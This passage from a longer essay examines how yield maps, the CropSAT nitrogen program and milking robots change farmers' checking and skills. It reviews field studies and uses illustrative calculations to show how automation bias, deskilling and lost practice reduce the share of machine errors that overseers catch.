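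Even an accurate yield map does not show how much nitrogen each spot should get. Alberta Agriculture called this the most serious problem in precision farming, giving the example of a knoll where no one knows how wheat would respond to less nitrogen. If the knoll yields poorly because its soil has eroded, extra fertiliser would be wasted. If the crop there ran short of nitrogen, replacing only what the harvest removed would leave it short again. The cause may also be something else. On his Dutch farm, van den Borne discovered that he had overlooked the effect of cultivation.

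### The precision trap

Visser and colleagues studied how the parts of a yield-mapping system work from day to day and found that digital farming is often "precisely inaccurate", meaning that its data are finely detailed but not close to the true values. A combine that takes one reading a second, at the speed and width in the example above, produces more than 600 readings per hectare, and every one of them can be 10 percent too high. A weighbridge gives only one figure for a whole trailer load, but that figure is accurate. Visser and colleagues argue that people mistake large amounts of detailed data for accurate data.

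They also argue that farmers do essential work to make these tools more accurate, through calibration, corroboration and interpretation. Farmers calibrate the monitor by adjusting it to agree with a weighed load. They corroborate the data by walking out to see whether the crop really is thin where the map shows it to be, and interpret the data when they realise that a low reading came from a narrow strip. Visser told Legal Planet that farmers constantly have to judge whether the data make sense and correct them if they don't. He contrasted this with a remark by the president of the European Agricultural Machinery Association, who called farmers "one of the weakest components" of digital agriculture.

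The precision trap is an exaggerated belief in the precision of big data that gradually erodes the checks on a farm, including non-digital measurements and the farmer's own observation. A farmer can fall into it while acting reasonably. Someone who weighs loads for three harvests and finds the yield monitor correct each time has a fairly good reason to stop weighing, but then nobody will notice if the sensor drifts in the fourth year.

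Visser and colleagues name opaque algorithms as one of three conditions that make the trap more dangerous. A farmer who knows that a plan multiplies yield by 20 can repeat the calculation and ask whether 20 is the right number for this field. The farmer cannot make these checks if the plan comes from a model that they cannot inspect.

The danger also grows as software moves from real-time measurement and advice towards forecasting. A farmer can check a reading of today's crop by walking to the spot, but cannot check a May forecast of August's yield until harvest. If the forecast then proves wrong, the error can always be blamed on the weather.

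The remaining condition is that farmers spend less of their day working in the field, so they have fewer chances to see anything that contradicts the software. This may be the most serious of the three. Farmers who are often among the crop can notice it failing without understanding the algorithm, but those who don't know what the field looks like would get little help from even a transparent formula.

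The speed of digital tools adds to the risk. A farmer whom Visser interviewed said that these tools generate and transmit errors, as well as data, very quickly. If a farm's devices are connected, one failure may also set off others before anyone can step in.

Visser and colleagues present the trap as a danger, so it is better to treat it as a hypothesis than as an established trend. To show that farmers now check less, researchers would have to record how often the same farmers weighed loads and walked their fields before adopting the software and again some years later. Visser and colleagues accept that a tool can be valuable without being extremely accurate, but they object to the lack of scrutiny of its errors.

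Developers trained early algorithms on the staple crops of the American Midwest, and Visser says that growers of less common crops, or farmers with complicated rotations, tend to get poorer results. He and his colleagues call this the precision divide. It is unfair to those farmers, but it might protect them from the precision trap, because they have reason to check a tool that is often obviously wrong. Farmers are more likely to miss subtle errors when a tool is nearly always right.

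### What CropSAT leaves to the farmer

Some programs, such as CropSAT, a free Swedish program that calculates nitrogen doses from satellite images, cannot produce a fertiliser plan until the farmer has made a judgement. The farmer chooses a field and an image, and CropSAT calculates a vegetation index, which indicates how much the crop has grown at each spot. The program then divides the range of index values into five classes. The farmer has to enter a nitrogen dose for each class, and CropSAT uses these doses to calculate the dose for every part of the field. The farmer transfers the result to the fertiliser spreader on a USB stick.

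CropSAT therefore provides the pattern, and the farmer decides how to respond, including whether to apply more or less nitrogen. A thin patch might need more to catch up, or less because the soil could never support a heavy crop.

Lundström and Lindblom (2018) studied how four farmers in south-west Sweden made such decisions for winter wheat. Their paper, *Considering farmers' situated knowledge of using agricultural decision support systems*, is part of Lundström's doctoral thesis, *Care in digital farming* (2022). Lundström chose four men, aged 32 to 62, who were already interested in the technology and whose farms covered 150 to 1,200 hectares. In 2015 she visited each of them three times in spring and once in autumn, and filmed them using the program, sometimes with an adviser or colleague.

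One farmer in his fifties had fertilised at variable rates for 15 years but was new to CropSAT. When he saw the image of one of his fields, he immediately explained that the weak part had lighter soil and had almost certainly received less manure over the years because it was far from the old farmhouse. "I could have drawn [the map] myself," he said. In a field he had farmed for 30 years, he pointed out a gravel ridge, a hollow and some heavy clay, and said that one area would still improve because the soil was cold. Someone who relied only on the colours might have thought the soil there was poor.

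Lundström and Lindblom call what the image added "tool-mediated seeing". The term comes from Goodwin and Goodwin (1996) and means using a tool to see something relevant to a task that a person could not see without it, as a submarine's crew does with a periscope. A farmer walking through a wheat field cannot see how growth varies across all 30 hectares. The satellite image shows the variation but not its cause. To find the cause, the farmer needs what Goodwin called professional vision, the trained ability to see what matters in one's line of work. Lundström and Lindblom call the combination of tool-mediated seeing and professional vision "enhanced professional vision".

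A younger farmer with a university education and less farming experience found the program harder to use, although he was very good with computers. His plan gave 80 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare as the main dose for wheat. He could see the same kind of pattern as the older man, but he did not know how far to vary the dose around that figure, and the "beautifully coloured map" did not show it. He phoned his adviser, and they settled the five doses after a long discussion.

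Another farmer and his adviser both thought the wheat was thin in one place because the soil had become compacted, but they disagreed about the cause. The adviser blamed salt from the road, which breaks down the structure of clay. The farmer remembered that a truck had come to collect straw bales stored there. "Of course," said the adviser. The image fit both explanations, and the farmer could add the second only because he knew what had happened there.

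The same two men used the satellite image to decide where to drive while calibrating a nitrogen sensor on the tractor, a use CropSAT's developers had not intended. In her thesis, Lundström calls this "tinkering", meaning that people keep adapting a tool to their situation and their situation to the tool.

Experienced farmers did not always check the sensor's maps. The man who could have drawn the map himself had worked with a tractor-mounted nitrogen sensor for years, as had his business partner, and both were used to adjusting it as they drove. When Lundström asked whether they looked at the sensor's maps afterwards, the partner answered, "Far too little." In autumn they put one of these maps beside a satellite image from the day after fertilising and struggled to compare them. They believed they could sometimes judge the crop better than the sensor, but had no detailed results to test this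 against.

The farmer recalled that in the early days their group had sat up until two in the morning. After 15 years the motivation had faded, and his partner said that they had "become blind to it" and needed new eyes. The loss of attention they describe sounds very much like the precision trap, but they put it down to routine and still did not accept the sensor's readings as fact. Checks can evidently lapse even when farmers have no exaggerated belief in the data.

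This study is better evidence of how farmers interpret an image than of whether they interpret it correctly. Lundström did not follow the farmers into the fields before these sessions and could not confirm that they carried out every decision. She also had a coordinating role in a network that included most Swedish developers of precision agriculture, and all four farmers liked the technology, so the favourable findings are unsurprising.

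Her thesis includes interviews she conducted in 2016 and 2017 with 14 Swedish crop advisers about CropSAT. Some did not use it, and others used it only if they had to. Some used it themselves and then told the farmer the result, and only a few worked through it with farmers. If the adviser chooses the five doses alone, the farmer receives a finished plan, just as if the software had made all the decisions.

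### Do farmers check what the software recommends?

Researchers who have interviewed crop farmers in other countries disagree about this. Gardezi and Stock (2021), in *Growing algorithmic governmentality*, describe farmers who trust the technology without examining it. In late 2019, the researchers held six focus groups across South Dakota, where large farms grow maize and soybeans, and Vermont, where farms are smaller and more varied. All 52 participants then completed a survey.

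Gardezi and Stock distinguish between strategic trust, which rests on experience of how well something works, and moralistic trust, which rests on a community's shared values. They argue that farmers' trust in precision agriculture is mostly moralistic. They say technology companies present data as superior to experience and early adopters as good, modern farmers, and that farmers come to see themselves in the same way. They also quote Tsouvalis and colleagues, who in 2000 described a change that "casts farmers as office managers rather than as cultivators".

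A university extension worker in South Dakota, whose job is to advise farmers, estimated that 5 percent of the farmers they had worked with reviewed their maps before the fertiliser went on, and found that "kind of shocking". Another extension worker complained about farmers who accepted a ridiculous recommendation from a cooperative because "They told me to". Many businesses that make such recommendations also sell the products they recommend.

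If 5 percent is roughly right, most of these farmers would have had no chance to notice a misplaced patch. But the figure is one adviser's impression of their own clients, and nobody counted. The farmers' own statements support the argument less well. One farmer listed reasons for doubt, such as a wrong yield map or a badly taken soil sample, and added that all these data were very valuable "if they're done correctly". Gardezi and Stock interpret this as moralistic trust, but it could equally be the view of someone who knows where the errors come from. In the survey, 43 percent of respondents from technology companies thought it at least somewhat important for a good farmer to have the most up-to-date equipment, while the farmers rated it lower.

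In a second article about the same focus groups, *Restoring sense out of disorder?*, Ogunyiola and Gardezi (2022) describe a more active role for farmers. They report that precision agriculture is changing what people expect of a good farmer. People now expect farmers to gather data, but also to be "validators" who use local knowledge to check what the models produce. A farmer in South Dakota wanted more sensors and technology, but also wanted people on the land to "ground truth" the results by comparing them with what is actually there. Every participant agreed that a good farmer scouts the field for insects, weeds or disease before spraying.

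People can agree with that ideal and still not live up to it. One extension worker in South Dakota said that farmers could now tell a plant's health without scouting in person. Others said that farmers collected plenty of data but that few understood how the models turned it into recommendations. People who don't understand how a recommendation was made can still compare it with the crop, but they are less likely to know which part of the crop to look at.

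Ogunyiola and Gardezi also quote a South Dakota farmer who trusted his instinct over the data. He planted 18,000 seeds where he would typically have planted 11,000 to 13,000, and applied 100 units more fertiliser than his soil samples indicated he needed. His maize yielded 190, while his neighbours got 120 to 130, their best yields ever. This is weak evidence for his judgement, because he changed two things at once in what was evidently an excellent year and had no comparison on his own land. The extra seed alone might have raised his yield, in which case the soil samples were accurate and he wasted the extra fertiliser.

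British farmers sound more sceptical. Rose, Morris and colleagues interviewed 45 farmers and 33 advisers in England and Wales, and held five focus groups, for *Exploring the spatialities of technological and user re-scripting* (2018). They found little evidence that anyone did exactly what a decision support tool recommended, and concluded that users never followed the tools blindly. One arable farmer said anybody who did was "on a hiding to nothing", meaning certain to lose.

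The usual reason was that the advice did not seem to be about their own land. One Welsh hill farmer said, "sometimes you just feel like they're talking about somewhere else". An arable farmer preferred his agronomist of forty years, because an agronomist builds up "a mental history of your farm and individual fields over time". His trust seems to rest on experience, but it also leaves some of the knowledge needed to question a fertiliser plan in the agronomist's head. If the agronomist retires, the farmer may lose a check that no one had recognised as part of the system.

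Rose and colleagues use the term "re-scripting" for the ways people and tools change each other. Users re-script a tool when they ignore its advice or use it in ways its designers did not intend. One adviser went further by abandoning a fertiliser program that farmers could not understand and designing a simpler one with their help. The new program converted hectares to acres and let farmers undo mistakes quickly.

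The tools also change what farmers are expected to do. Farmers said they made most of their decisions in the field, the truck or the tractor, and one said in bed at two o'clock in the morning. Most assumed that software would require them to sit in an office, and several resented it. A livestock farmer in one of the focus groups complained that "all these fancy technical things" already meant spending more time away from the animals. So farmers can become more distant from the field, as Visser and colleagues fear, even if they do not trust the software at all.

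### Why the findings differ

The mix of participants partly explains this. Ogunyiola and Gardezi report that only six of the 52 Americans joined the focus groups as farmers. Another 22 were academics or extension workers, 15 came from non-profit organisations and nine developed technology, although more than half of those in the extension and non-profit categories also farmed on the side. The British sample contained far more farmers, but 19 of the 45 kept livestock in the uplands, and some interviewees hardly used decision support tools, so they had little chance to become dependent on them.

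The tools also differed, and this probably explains more. The British study covered tools ranging from paper guides to phone apps. One example is a manure calculator, which requires the farmer to enter the field size, crop, manure type and spreading rate, and so to think about the field at least briefly. The extension worker in South Dakota was talking about expensive maps that farmers had bought from cooperatives and retailers and could apply without looking at them. On Stone's scale, these maps are closer to technologies that make decisions for the farmer. CropSAT is somewhere in between, depending on who enters the five doses.

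The studies' methods also limit the evidence. The British farmers were describing their own behaviour, and few people would tell an interviewer that they obey a computer without thinking. The most worrying American evidence came from advisers describing other people's behaviour, and they may remember their most careless clients best. Lundström watched what farmers did, but she observed only four, and they knew she was filming.

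The researchers' theories also influenced what they found. Two articles co-written by Gardezi draw on the same American discussions, but one concludes that farmers are giving in to the authority of algorithms, and the other that farmers are learning to validate them. Lundström and Lindblom acknowledge that their theoretical perspective determined what they considered relevant.

All this fieldwork took place in 2019 or earlier, and none of it measured how often farmers miss an error. Researchers could test this directly by taking an accurate map of a farmer's own field, moving one patch by 20 metres, and seeing whether the farmer noticed before approving the fertiliser plan. They could also record whether anyone opened or changed the map before the spreader went out.

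The British and American accounts may both be true. Farmers who say they never follow a tool blindly are probably thinking of times when its advice looked wrong and they rejected it. That habit is useful, but it offers little protection against a faulty plan that looks right. The farmer with the shifted map could sincerely make the same claim and still spread 160 kilograms of nitrogen on the gravel, because nothing in the plan looked wrong.

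## Milking robots: what changes when people stop handling the cows

Dairy farmers who milk in a parlour come within arm's reach of every cow two or three times a day. At each milking they see how each cow walks, notice whether her udder is swollen, and can squirt out the first milk from each teat to check for clots. A milking robot milks the cows without them. Farmers who buy one still need the stockperson's eye, the trained ability to tell from a cow's look and behaviour that something is wrong, but they lose the daily routine in which many of them learned it.

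### How a milking robot works

A robot milks one cow at a time, day and night. Each cow walks into the stall by herself, usually for the feed it dispenses, and a robotic arm uses sensors to find her teats. Some barns let the cows come to the robot when they choose, while others steer them with one-way gates. *Re-capturing bovine life* (Holloway, Bear and Wilkinson, 2014) puts the price at about £80,000 per robot, with one needed for about every 60 cows.

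The machine also takes measurements that no milker could. It records the yield of each quarter of the udder and the milk's electrical conductivity, which tends to rise in mastitis because inflamed blood vessels leak and change the balance of salts in the milk. Some robots also check for blood or count the milk's somatic cells, which increase when the udder is infected. Collars record how much each cow moves, since high activity can mean she is ready to mate and low activity can mean she is lame.

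Software compares the readings with set thresholds and lists the cows that may need attention. One manufacturer told Holloway and colleagues that a core strength of the system was "managing by exception", in which the farmer concentrates on the listed cows and leaves the rest alone. Another, DeLaval, advertised its robot with the line "Your cows can no longer hold any secrets from you!" A milker in a parlour sees every cow, including those that nobody suspects of being ill, whereas a farmer who manages by exception looks mainly at the cows picked out from the sensor readings.

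Farmers can use the time they save to look at the other cows. Kaarlenkaski (2023) interviewed 14 people on nine Finnish robot farms for *Cows and Humans as Technology Users*. They typically still spent two to four hours in the cowshed twice a day when nothing went wrong, though the work was lighter and the hours more flexible.

Holloway, Wilkinson and Bear (2014), in *Robotic milking technologies and renegotiating situated ethical relationships on UK dairy farms*, quote a conventional farmer who had heard that robot owners spent as long with their cows as before. "Why would you automate a job just to stand in the cowshed?" he asked, adding that he was not mad on cows. If he bought a robot, he would probably stop both milking and inspecting his cows.

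### More skill or less attention?

Butler and Holloway recruited farmers with milking robots through the manufacturers and asked each to name a neighbour who milked conventionally. They also observed three farms for a week each: an established robot farm, an agricultural college that used both systems, and a farm that was switching to robots.

Many of the robot users said that using one took more skill with cows, and more discipline, than using a parlour. "The robot is not an easy option," said one. Manufacturers say the same, and they also suggested whom to interview, so it is hard to know how far the users were speaking from experience. Another user thought that robots would never replace a good cowman, but that their data let you make decisions "without necessarily having to be the greatest cowman in the world". Both views may be right, since the data could bring a mediocre stockperson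 up to a decent standard even if the best results still depend on a good eye for cows.

The most specific account came from a user whose staff opened five reports first thing every morning to find out which cows to look at. He said that because "we're never handling these cows", you needed both "a damn good stockman's eye" and enough computer literacy to work out why a cow had not been milked or why her yield had changed.

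Some of the neighbours thought that farmers with robots became less attentive. One was appalled by the mess in a robot owner's shed, although he blamed the way the man kept his cows and not the robot. The shed may well have been untidy before the robot came, and farmers who have decided against an expensive machine have some reason to think poorly of it.

Another conventional farmer's equipment also measured conductivity, but he took little notice of the list because "we've had our hands on that cow that day". He admitted, though, that "sometimes it will tell you before you spot it". He could check each cow by hand and with sensors, even if he used the sensors less than he could have, whereas a robot owner who stays out of the shed has only the sensors.

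Holloway and colleagues drew on the same research project, so their findings are not independent support, but they describe in more detail what a milker notices. A farmer they call David milked about 300 cows in a parlour in North Yorkshire. Cows tend to come in for milking in roughly the same order each day. David suspected something was wrong if a cow that usually came early turned up at the back, or if her udder was slack. He put cows that were behaving out of character in a separate pen and took their temperature.

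On a robot farm, cows come to be milked one by one around the clock rather than queuing together. The software records how often each cow visits, so a farmer could notice a change in the figures, but only if they knew that cow's habits and thought to look.

Holloway and colleagues describe a worry among farmers that the cow becomes "hidden" in the technology. A Dutch developer recalled that at the end of one of his first talks on automatic milking, a man at the back asked, "do you see the cows between all that iron?" The farmer who said that a robot cannot see whether a cow is bright and alert had a similar concern. Butler and Holloway present him as a non-user, but Holloway and colleagues attribute the same words to someone who had experienced both systems, so he may have known robotic milking first-hand.

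But being near cows did not always mean paying attention to them. One robot user said that in his old parlour he had shouted at the cows, sent a few in, milked them, "and that was the end of it". Now he wandered quietly among them and felt he knew them much better. Simon, a farmer in East Yorkshire who had installed robots for his 120 cows, said they had become calmer from the first day because nobody herded them any more. Groups of thirty or forty visitors could stand in the shed without disturbing them. Calm cows are easier to observe, and perhaps easier to understand, than cows trying to get away.

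But some farmers took the cows' calmness as a reason to keep their distance. One told Holloway and colleagues that things went better the less he was in the shed, because the cows "don't like being handled much". Some of the Finnish farmers even described a good cow as invisible. "It takes care of itself," one told Kaarlenkaski. But if nobody has had a reason to watch such a cow while she is healthy, nobody will know what is unusual for her when she falls ill.

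### When the data come too late

Lundström and Lindblom, who had earlier filmed Swedish farmers using CropSAT, turned to milking robots in a larger study, *Care in dairy farming with automatic milking systems* (2021). They analysed questionnaires from 188 farm owners, interviewed nine farmers and visited three of the farms. Eight of the nine farmers had robots, and the other had gone back to conventional milking.

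Almost 90 percent of the owners agreed at least partly that the robot's data had increased their knowledge of individual cows. Among the 154 who had also milked conventionally, almost 70 percent said that the robot had increased the need for a stockperson's eye, at least to some extent, and only a few percent said that it had reduced it. The researchers distributed the questionnaire through the newsletters of two robot manufacturers and a Facebook group for robot farmers. They could not calculate a response rate, and owners who were pleased with their robots may have been more likely to answer.

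The interviews suggest why farmers who know more about each cow also need to be better at observing them. One farmer praised the lists that staff checked every morning and night, and said that checking them often revealed an illness before the cow became really sick. But some other interviewees held that somebody walking through the herd should already have found a sick cow by the time the robot identifies her. One of them said that relying on the robot was fine "if you want to be half a day too late all the time", because "a sick cow doesn't go to get milked" and all the data come from cows that visit the robot or a feeding station.

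So the illness itself can cut off the data. The software does list cows that are overdue for milking, but healthy cows can be overdue too. Simon had two that lay in their cubicles leaking milk unless he fetched them. He was sure nothing was wrong with them and called them lazy. For the first few hours, a lazy cow and a cow that feels too ill to get up may look the same on the list.

Knowing the herd helps a great deal. Simon would have good reason to hurry to the shed if a third cow appeared beside the usual two. The same knowledge could mislead him if one of the lazy cows fell ill, because he would already have an explanation for her absence. He would need to go and look at her and notice that she was lying differently or had stopped chewing the cud.

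### How many mastitis alerts are real

Two rates describe how well a robot detects mastitis. Sensitivity is the share of sick cows that it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cows that it correctly leaves alone. The usual minimum targets are 80 percent and 99 percent. For any group of cows or milkings:

true alerts = sensitivity × number sick

false alerts = (1 − specificity) × number healthy

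Suppose a herd provides 350 milkings a day and one of them is from a cow with clinical mastitis, meaning her milk is visibly abnormal. A system that just met both targets would produce 0.80 × 1 = 0.8 true alerts a day and 0.01 × 349 ≈ 3.5 false ones, so only about one alert in five would be real. Over five days, the farmer would receive 21 or 22 alerts, four of them real, and the system would miss one sick cow.

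Most alerts are false because healthy milkings outnumber sick ones by 349 to one, and even a very small error rate among the healthy ones produces more false alerts than real ones. If specificity fell to 90 percent, the farmer would get about 35 false alerts a day and only one alert in 45 would be real.

Robots on working farms fall short of the targets. *Sensitivity and Specificity for the Detection of Clinical Mastitis* (2022) reports on 114 farms in Bavaria, Germany, where technicians examined the udder and milk of every cow in the robot herds and compared the results with the robots' warning lists. Of the 7,096 cows in the analysis, 239 had clinical mastitis. The table gives the published rates for each make of robot. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from those rates and the number of cows examined.

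| Manufacturer | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sick cows missed | Share of alerts that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeLaval | 61.4% | 89.3% | 27 of 70 | 19% |
| GEA | 75.9% | 79.2% | 13 of 54 | 11% |
| Lely | 78.2% | 86.2% | 17 of 78 | 18% |
| Lemmer-Fullwood | 67.6% | 92.2% | 12 of 37 | 18% |

All four makes fell well short of 99 percent specificity. The share of alerts that were real is still close to that in the illustration because the technicians counted cows instead of milkings, and 3.4 percent of the cows were sick on the day of the visit. Altogether the robots missed 69 of the 239 sick cows, or 29 percent. The researchers still considered detection satisfactory because, allowing for statistical uncertainty, three of the four makes could have reached 80 percent sensitivity. They were more concerned about the milk and labour that false alerts would waste.

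Some of the false alerts were probably meaningful. The robot was less likely to class cows as healthy if they had raised cell counts in both of their last two monthly milk tests. Many of these cows may have had subclinical mastitis, an infection that does not visibly change the milk. A farmer who dismisses an alert because the milk looks normal may overlook a cow worth watching.

To sort the alerts, a farmer needs to know what else could have caused the reading. Conductivity also varies with how long ago the cow calved, cell counts vary with her breed, and the colour of milk varies with its fat content. The farm's records may show that she calved last week or had mastitis in the spring, but somebody still has to examine her milk, feel the udder for heat or hardness and judge whether she looks ill.

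Farmers who apply this knowledge only to cows on the list will not catch the sick cows that the list misses. If a sick cow's readings stay below the threshold, her milking looks like the hundreds of healthy ones recorded beside it. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these cows but also make the list longer.

Farmers may examine very few of the cows that a milking robot flags. When researchers followed seven Dutch robot farms for three weeks, the farmers checked only about 3 percent of the mastitis alerts. Of the alerts they checked, 67 percent were real, but they missed 74 percent of the mastitis cases the robot had flagged. They seem to have been very good at recognising convincing alerts, but to have left the unconvincing ones unchecked.

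Seven farms in one region are too few to establish a general rate, and some of the cows that nobody checked may have recovered without treatment. A milker in a parlour would have handled all of those cows but might still have missed the mastitis.

In *Survey on dairy farmers' management practices* (2023), 68 percent of 47 Bavarian robot owners said they checked the warning lists twice a day. The median time they reported was five minutes a day, which is enough to read a list but hardly enough to find and examine several cows in a barn. The Dutch farmers may have read their lists just as regularly, so the survey doesn't necessarily show that the German farmers were more diligent.

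Better software could reduce the number of false alerts, but it may depend on the same farmers. Bonestroo (2022), in *Sensor-based mastitis management in automatic milking system farms*, proposes that a detection system built on events that users have detected can never outperform those users. "Never" seems too strong, because software that learns from many farms could average out their random mistakes. But if farmers everywhere tended to overlook the same mild cases, their records would list those cows as healthy, and the software would learn to overlook them too.

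### Alarms, new skills and the search for staff

Farmers can leave a warning list until morning, but somebody has to be on call day and night to answer an alarm about a stopped robot. One robot may serve 60 or 70 cows with little time to spare, and cows that wait too long to be milked give less milk and may become ill.

About half of the Swedish owners said night alarms caused them at least some mental stress. One told Lundström and Lindblom that they might leave the cinema and discover the phone had been ringing for an hour. Another took holidays in the United States, where the night alarms from Sweden arrived in the evening, and kept a helper at home for problems that nobody could solve online. Of the owners who had worked with both systems, about a third found the robot more mentally stressful, a third found it less stressful, and a third noticed no difference. More than 90 percent said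 it had reduced physical strain.

People also learned new skills by working with the robots. During one farm visit, a farmer broke off the conversation because she could hear that the robot had a problem. "My husband can't hear the noise, but I can," she said. Lundström and Lindblom call this "tool-mediated hearing" and observed it on two farms. Like a stockperson's eye, it is tacit knowledge, but it concerns the machine and will not help her recognise a sick cow that stays away from the robot.

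Other new skills had people working directly with the cows again. A British robot user had expected to get rid of a cow that the machine could not milk, until he worked out how to turn off the air to the arm and attach the cups by hand. Finnish farmers put plastic slabs under a cow's hind feet to raise her udder, or moved her teats into position with a stick. One Swedish farmer began washing the outside of the teat cups every day with washing-up liquid instead of just hot water, and reported no new cases of mastitis. He had no comparison group, so something else may have helped, but the change was his own idea and he was clearly still learning from his results.

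Owners found it hard to hire people with this range of abilities. The man who had seven nights of alarms told Butler and Holloway that "you can put any muppet in a parlour within reason", but that only he could run the robot. A Swedish farmer said that employees on a robot farm had to make more decisions themselves and know much more of the basics than someone standing in a milking pit. One of the nine farmers Lundström and Lindblom interviewed was closing the business because of staffing problems. Others found that robots made it easier to attract competent workers or to manage when workers left.

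Hiring an adviser did not necessarily supply the missing knowledge. About half of the owners said they needed more help using the robot's data, but one farmer complained of having to teach young advisers about cows while paying them 900 kronor an hour. The milking pit had given beginners a useful job that kept them among the animals. If owners of robot farms want only people who can already recognise a sick cow, those people have to learn to do so somewhere else.

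### Has the stockperson's eye improved?

The skills a dairy farmer uses have evidently shifted. Robot owners spend less time handling udders and more time interpreting figures, keeping the machine running and watching cows go about their day. Some of these skills have also grown among committed owners. The farmer who can hear a fault that her husband misses could not have learned that skill in a parlour.

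It is much less clear whether these owners have become better at noticing illness. The 70 percent who say that a robot requires a better eye are describing what the job demands, which does not mean they have acquired the skill. Knowing more about a cow's milk yield and conductivity is also different from recognising that she looks unwell. None of these researchers measured the skill before and after a robot arrived. They could have asked the same farmers to pick out the sick cows in a herd before installation and two years later, and compared the answers with a vet's examination.

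The samples also over-represented people who took an interest in their animals. One Finnish farmer told Kaarlenkaski that anybody without an "eye for cattle" should forget about this kind of work or employ somebody who had one. Farmers who bought a robot to spend less time with their cows were probably less likely to answer a questionnaire about it or let a researcher visit.

Most of the Swedish owners had learned the work before they bought a robot. Of the 188, 154 had also milked conventionally, and half were over 50. They may be using what they learned in the parlour to interpret the robot's data. Lundström and Lindblom did not report separately on the 34 who had never milked any other way, and it would be useful to know how well those owners can spot a sick cow that is not on the list.

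## How lost practice leads to missed errors

A farmer with a milking robot can miss a sick cow in several ways. He may never look at her because she was not on the morning's list. He may look at her and see nothing wrong. Or he may see that she is ill but do nothing useful, perhaps because the decision is up to somebody else. To catch an error, an overseer has to look at the case independently of the machine's output, recognise the error and act on it. The chance of catching it is therefore a product:

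catch rate = chance of looking × chance of recognising the error after looking × chance of acting after recognising it

*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews research on failure detection and describes a similar scheme that Curry and Gai proposed in 1976, with steps for detection, identification and corrective action. When failures are subtle, looking needs to be a separate step because there is no alarm to indicate which case needs the overseer's attention.

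### What weakens each step

| Process | What happens | Step it mainly weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The overseer accepts the machine's output over other evidence | Recognising, and often looking |
| Deskilling | The overseer loses a skill or stops keeping it up to date | Recognising, and acting if the correction takes skill |
| Never-skilling | A newcomer never acquires the skill because the machine does the tasks on which people used to learn it | The same steps as deskilling |
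| Lost feedback | The overseer stops finding out which judgements were wrong | Recognising, after a delay |
| Lost authority | The overseer can no longer change the outcome | Acting |

Automation bias and deskilling can look the same from outside, since in both cases a person approves a wrong recommendation. One way to tell them apart is to hide the machine's output and ask the person for a judgement. Someone who judges well alone but goes along with a wrong recommendation has automation bias, while someone who used to judge well alone and no longer does has lost skill. Newcomers who never judged well have missed the chance to learn, so reminding them to be vigilant will not help much.

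Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, call never-skilling "upskilling inhibition". They found that some medical papers treat over-reliance as a cause of deskilling, while others treat it as a result. Both could be true of the same doctor, who would have more reason to rely on the software as her skill declined. They also found that conclusive evidence was limited and much of the discussion was speculative.

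People can stop looking while still appearing to check. The precision trap on arable farms is one example, and the use of AI agents is another. These programs carry out many steps by themselves and ask the user to approve some of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who have approved many requests stop paying close attention to them.

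Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Losing authority probably weakens the earlier steps too, because an employee who cannot change a fertiliser plan has little reason to study it.

### Worse checking with better results

An invented example shows how losses at each step compound. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in every 1,000 cases. Its overseer properly checks 80 percent of the cases, recognises 70 percent of the errors in those she checks, and acts on 90 percent of the errors she recognises. She therefore catches about 50 of the 100 errors (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.50). Some years later, the three rates have fallen to 50, 40 and 70 percent, and she catches only 14 (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.14). Each rate has fallen by less than half, but she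 catches 72 percent fewer errors.

Meanwhile the manufacturer has improved the machine. Whether the results get better depends on how much:

| Per 1,000 cases | At first | Later, if errors fall to 40 | Later, if errors fall to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine errors | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Errors caught | 50 | 6 | 8 |
| Errors not caught | 50 | 34 | 52 |

As long as the machine makes fewer than about 58 errors, fewer get through than before, even though the overseer has become much worse at catching them. Results can therefore improve while oversight weakens, as they did in Warangal, where yields rose with a seed that farmers could not assess. The loss of oversight still lets more errors through than necessary. With her old catch rate and the better machine, only 20 would get through instead of 34.

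The number of errors caught is a poor guide to the number missed. It falls steeply in both later scenarios, and a manager who saw it drop from 50 to 8 might conclude that the new machine was working well, even though more errors were getting through. To estimate how many were missed, someone would have to re-examine a sample of the cases the overseer had passed.

The catch rate could also fall without any loss of skill if the manufacturer had removed the obvious errors and left the subtle ones. Some failures are much harder to notice than others. In a 1968 simulator experiment that Gawron describes, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot went dead, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly steered the aircraft off course.

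### A simple model of practice

A second calculation, also only an illustration, shows how skill might depend on the share of work that a person still does by hand. Let skill run from 0 to 1, and let p be that share, g the rate of learning and d the rate of forgetting. Each year, practice closes part of the gap between the person's present skill and 1, and forgetting removes part of the skill already there:

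change in skill = gp(1 − skill) − d × skill

Skill settles where learning and forgetting balance:

skill = gp ÷ (d + gp)

With g = 0.3 and d = 0.1, someone who does all the work by hand settles at 0.75, someone who does half of it settles at 0.60, and someone who does a tenth settles at 0.23. Handing over the first half of the work lowers the level by 0.15, but handing over the next 40 percent lowers it by another 0.37, so a firm that delegates gradually may see little harm until late in the process.

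The decline also takes time. An expert with a skill level of 0.75 who cuts her manual work to a tenth falls only about halfway to 0.23 in five years. A beginner who never does more manual work than that rises towards 0.23 but never exceeds it. In the long run both have the same skill, though the expert would have been the better overseer for many years.

The model uses made-up rates and leaves out a great deal. It treats skill as one quantity and all practice as equally useful, although a tenth of the work could teach a lot if it consisted of the hardest cases. It does not include what people learn from colleagues or from watching the machine, or the fact that people relearn an old skill faster than they first learned it. It also does not separate doing a task from judging one.

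### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants, is the classic account of how automation weakens the skills of the people who oversee it. Bainbridge observed that designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators with the rest, which often includes emergencies. Emergencies require more skill than usual, but physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one".

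An operator who is out of practice tends to overcorrect, which makes the process swing around its target. The operator then finds it hard to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsiness, so losing the ability to do the job can also make it harder to judge what is wrong.

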